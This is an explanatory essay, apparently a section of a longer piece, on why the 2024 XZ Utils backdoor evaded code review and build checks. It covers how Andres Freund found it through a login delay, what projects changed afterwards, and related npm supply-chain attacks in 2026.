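In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen found the commit no worse than ordinary sloppy work. It added test data but no test code, which another XZ developer might have questioned. But Collin wrote in his review notes for the Tukaani project, which includes XZ Utils, that the existing test script picks up every file in the folder. The missing code was therefore a weaker clue than it looks. The commit also went into the repository without a pull request. Requiring a second person's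 approval would have sent it to Collin, but he would still have had to judge a file he couldn't read.

The build instructions never appeared in a repository diff at all. Reading diffs therefore wouldn't have joined the parts, however carefully someone read them.

Some of the attacker's other changes were readable and still got through. One stray character in a build file switched off a sandbox for the `xz` program. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the character. After the disclosure, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one. He published a first draft of his notes in mid-April and a finished version at the end of May. The review took him weeks even though he knew the code best and knew that something was wrong with it.

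### Call graphs and slices

The accounts of the attack don't describe anyone trying these two methods, so the conclusions about them are inferences from how the parts were connected.

A call graph of XZ's source would have left out the harmful functions because they weren't in the source. A call graph of the login server would have shown the key check calling the usual function in a cryptography library, which was correct until the backdoor redirected the call as the server started. Static graphs tend to miss this kind of run-time change.

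A much simpler graph, showing which programs load which libraries, would have been more useful because it would have shown that the login server loaded liblzma. That would have given someone a reason to ask why a compression library was there and to read it as closely as the login code, though the graph wouldn't have revealed the backdoor itself.

A backward slice from the decision to accept a login has the same gap. OpenSSH's source doesn't use any value from liblzma in that decision, so the slicer has no chain of dependences to follow. Weiser's cautious rule for unavailable code would add liblzma to the slice, but it would also add every other library in the server, and the reviewer couldn't tell which one to suspect.

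A dynamic slice of a login on an affected machine could have connected the last two parts, because a recording of the login would include the jump into liblzma. But someone would first have needed a reason to record that login.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

This check lists every difference between a release archive and the repository at the same version. In XZ Utils, it would have listed the altered build file, and anyone who worked out what that file did would have been led to the test files. This check was the most likely of all the ways to examine the code without running it to show how the parts of the backdoor were connected.

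The backdoor was hard to spot because the release archive and the repository differ in many harmless ways. Kekäläinen compared the two for a clean later version, 5.8.1. The archive had dozens of additional files, and one generated script was 26,434 lines long. The archive also had a legitimate file with the same name as the malicious one. He concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor.

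He did find one clue in the file's version number, which was 30, while copies in other Debian packages were numbered 3 or 5. He rightly thought that checking such things by hand would take an absurd amount of work, but a program could do it easily because many of these build files are copies of published ones. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), Malka prints the differences between the altered file and the standard one, which come to fewer than 30 added lines. A reviewer who received only those lines would have had a far better chance of spotting the backdoor than one who received the whole archive. However, the lines look like ordinary build code, so the reviewer would still have had to work out what they did.

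Many other packages had the same gap between archive and repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on. Only 10 came from the exact copy of the repository that a hosting site generates automatically. The researchers couldn't establish where the code for 9 others had come from.

The attacker could also have adapted. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a thread on a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the build instructions there. Another participant gave the opposing argument that more developers build and test from the repository, so more of them might have noticed. Both are guesses, but Bernat's seems hard to dismiss because the test files were in the repository for five weeks and nobody objected to them.

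### Building the program twice

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets the same program, bit for bit. If a distributed program doesn't match an independent build, someone may have tampered with it.

*Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) claims that reproducible builds would have prevented the XZ attack, because users could have compared the archive with one generated from the repository. But a project's maintainers have to make the archive reproducible, and one of XZ's maintainers was the attacker. Reproducing only the final program doesn't help either because, as Lins and colleagues point out, a reproducible build that starts from a bad archive produces the same bad program every time.

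Malka, who develops the Linux distribution NixOS, tried a better version on the real backdoor. He built liblzma once from the release archive and once from the repository, and the two results were identical. The malicious instructions added the backdoor only when they detected the kind of build that Debian or Fedora uses, so the NixOS version had never contained it. When Malka changed one setting to imitate such a build, the library from the archive contained extra functions and was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository.

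His test therefore succeeded only after he knew which setting to change. Debian or Fedora would presumably have met the condition automatically, so the same comparison there should have shown within hours of the release that the archive contained something that affected the program. Comparing the sources would have meant reading thousands of generated lines, whereas most of the harmless differences disappear in the finished program.

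The method works only if builds are reproducible. XZ's build was reproducible in all 17 NixOS versions from 2017 to 2023 that Malka tested, but in 12 of them one or two other basic packages were not. Somebody also has to do the second build and act on the result, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist. The comparison would also find nothing if the attacker put the malicious build instructions in the repository, because both builds would then contain the backdoor.

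### How a delay of half a second exposed it

Freund found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his Debian test machines were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. He had not set out to review XZ Utils.

1. He timed a login with a username that didn't exist. The server should refuse such a login quickly, and it used to take 0.299 seconds. With the new liblzma, it took 0.807 seconds.
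2. He recorded which instructions the processor executed, with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two runs diverged. The slow step was code in liblzma that searched the server's memory for the functions it wanted to replace.
3. In a recording of a login, he saw the server call the function that checks keys and end up in liblzma. A compression library has no business there.
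4. He thought at first that someone had tampered with Debian's package. When he looked further back, he found the altered build file in XZ's own archives, and then the test files.

Running the server brought the parts together, regardless of who maintained each one or whether anyone had its source. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, could then work backwards from the symptom to each part.

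The backdoor was almost missed, though. Red Hat's distributions had started getting Valgrind errors on 4 March, more than three weeks before the disclosure. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection, then new test files that removed the real cause, and people accepted the explanation. Noticing an error only helps if someone keeps investigating until the explanation makes sense. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, so a test using those tools would have found nothing. Kekäläinen thinks that without the delay it would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years.

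### What projects have changed

Within days, Arch Linux and Haiku, another operating system, switched to building XZ Utils from its repository. Collin removed the startup feature and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. He left the malicious test files in the repository's history, since they are harmless without the trigger. Any future files for the feature they supposedly tested will come with the program that generates them, which reviewers can read. Lins and colleagues recommend the same for test data in general.

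PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues that other projects should do the same, so that people can spend their time auditing the repository rather than thousands of generated files. Malka has proposed that NixOS automatically compare the two builds for its most basic packages.

Debian has changed less. Kekäläinen, whose audit used Debian files from October 2025, knew of no system there for checking that source archives come from the projects they are attributed to. About 93 percent of Debian's source packages were on its Git server, but Debian's rules didn't require this, and the packages for Bash, a basic command-line program, weren't in version control at all.

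A change to systemd would probably have stopped the attack even if nobody had detected the backdoor. In February 2024, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, to reduce dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox writes that the change appears to have been enough to defeat the backdoor, and that the attacker may have rushed because it was coming. Lins and colleagues also suggest running compression code in its own sandbox, as web browsers do with their riskiest parts. A sandboxed liblzma could not have replaced functions in the login server. Few developers separate libraries this way, mainly because it takes a lot of work.

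### Two halves of an attack in 2026

In May 2026, attackers published harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), each package contained a program that steals passwords and access keys. The command to run it was in a second package, hosted elsewhere, which the first listed as an optional dependency. Someone who read only one of the two would see either a file that nothing in the package appeared to run or a command to run a file the package didn't contain.

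The packages also carried valid SLSA provenance, a signed record of how and where a package was built. The records were accurate because the attackers had taken over TanStack's own release process. The records therefore confirmed the packages' origin but didn't show that their contents were safe.

Six security companies, including Socket and StepSecurity, published analyses of the packages, which suggests that outside firms examining published packages caught the attack, not reviewers of TanStack's source code. In a related attack that month, 637 versions of 317 packages appeared in 22 minutes, all with the same hidden program, according to the company SafeDep in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). Outside firms can use this pattern as a signal of an attack, but nobody could see it by reviewing one package.

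Attackers still exploit differences between a package's archive and its repository. In January 2026, Socket reported harmful versions of two packages from dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026), the copies on GitHub were clean. An automatic comparison would probably have flagged the difference, but it would have had to ignore the harmless differences that many packages have.

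### What one discovered backdoor cannot show

Freund found the XZ backdoor because it slowed down the login server. A better-written version might have caused no delay and gone undetected. The attacks people discover are likely to be the ones with visible side effects, so they are a poor guide to undiscovered attacks.

One discovery is also very weak evidence of how many similar backdoors exist, because the average number of discoveries is the number of backdoors multiplied by the chance that someone notices each one.

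```
 1 backdoor,  90% chance of discovery:    1 × 0.9  = 0.9 found on average
10 backdoors, 10% chance of discovery:   10 × 0.1  = 1 found on average
```

Both situations fit what happened, and nobody knows how likely discovery was. Lins and colleagues write that the security community has to assume other attacks of this complexity are under way, in commercial software as well as open-source projects. Kekäläinen fears the same about Debian. There is some evidence that other people have tried the first step, though it too comes from an attempt that somebody noticed. In April 2024, two open-source foundations reported a credible but failed attempt to take over a project (oss-security mailing list, 2024).
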